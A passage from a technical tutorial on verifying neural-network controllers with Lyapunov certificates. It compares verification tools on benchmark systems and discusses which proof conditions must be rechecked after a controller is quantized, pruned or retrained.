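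Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network for V, and their tool finds all of its linear pieces. On each piece, V is positive if it is positive at the corners, and its slope is constant, so the tool only has to bound the plant's motion. Finding the pieces can still take exponential time. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that even checking whether V is positive is co-NP-complete. The table gives the average combined time for training and certification in seconds, with a limit of one hour per run.

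| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method with α,β-CROWN | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, states within ±10 | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-joint arm with network controller, states within ±π/8 | 4 | timeout | timeout | no usable certificate | 3,194 |
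| Epidemic model, infection levels from 0 to 1 | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |
| Excluded radius | | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | about 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

Only the pendulum and the arm have a network controller. In a separate test on finished certificates, Hyperlyve checked the arm's certificate in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN timed out after an hour on a graphics processor. For the pendulum, Hyperlyve took 6.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 14.7. The team ran these comparisons itself, on certificates trained with its own tool.

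Hyperlyve's certificate covers only the largest sublevel set of V inside the given domain, so the claim that it certifies the whole domain is too strong. Its three tests check that V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falling, but not that trajectories stay in the domain. For example, the polynomial system in the table is ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂. At x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 5, x₁ grows at a rate of 36 and soon passes 10, beyond which V is unchecked. This particular system does converge from every state, but a different proof shows that. The two-stage method and LyZNet certify a region of attraction, so the four tools don't prove quite the same thing.

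Competition benchmarks have moved toward problems that standard network verifiers accept. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included the planar quadrotor with its nonlinear equations, a small ReLU controller and a quadratic V. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the α,β-CROWN team replaced those equations with a ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof on that benchmark therefore applies to the learned model, and only within rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

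### What has to be proved again for a derived controller?

Quantizing, pruning or retraining the controller doesn't affect whether V is positive, so that part of the proof survives. The decrease condition and the invariance of S both involve the controller's output, and the engineer has to check them again. The old V is a good first candidate. With V = x², several controllers derived from the original in the small plant give these results:

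| Derived controller | V(x⁺) divided by V(x) | Where V falls on the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated weights, u = −0.6875x | 0.26 | everywhere except the target |
| Retrained, u = −0.54x | 0.44 | everywhere except the target |
| Second neuron deleted | 0.25 for x > 0, 1.44 for x < 0 | only for x > 0 |
| Output rounded to multiples of 0.1 | varies | only for \|x\| above about 0.071 |

With more state variables, a failed check may mean only that the old Lyapunov function V doesn't suit the new controller, and retraining V can make the proof succeed.

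An engineer who expects many derived controllers can include their error in the original proof. The tutorial has a theorem for bounded disturbances, and the output error e can take the role of the disturbance. The verifier has to show that

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(e),

where ψ(e) never exceeds ν and ν/κ is at most ρ. The state then stays in the sublevel set. For the small plant, (0.5x + e)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2e² always holds, so κ = 0.5 and ν = 2ε². With ρ = 1, the theorem allows any ε up to 0.5 and implies that the state ends up within 2ε of zero. Both agree with the direct calculations.

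To cover asymptotic stability as well, the query must use an error that shrinks with the state. Setting e = w|x| and letting w range over [−L, L] does this. A single successful proof then applies to every derived controller whose error is at most L|x|. In the small plant, the proof succeeds for any L below 0.5.

No published method from 2025 or 2026 seems to transfer a Lyapunov certificate to a quantized or pruned controller. Shamrai's formula for pruned networks comes closest, but it bounds the output error and contains no Lyapunov function. For a network without constants, his bound is proportional to the size of the state, so it gives a value for L directly. With the truncated weights, that value is 0.025, which is twice the true value but far below 0.5, and this proves that the truncated copy converges. The earlier bound of 0.99 for the network with its second neuron deleted is too large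 to prove convergence.

These results assume that only the weights have changed and the arithmetic is exact. As the previous section explained, fixed-point arithmetic can leave an unstable plant oscillating near the target, in which case no Lyapunov function can prove that it converges to the target. The best available certificate then has a hole around the target large enough to contain the oscillation. Hyperlyve can't produce such a certificate, because its theorems require a continuously differentiable closed loop, and a fixed-point controller changes its output in steps.
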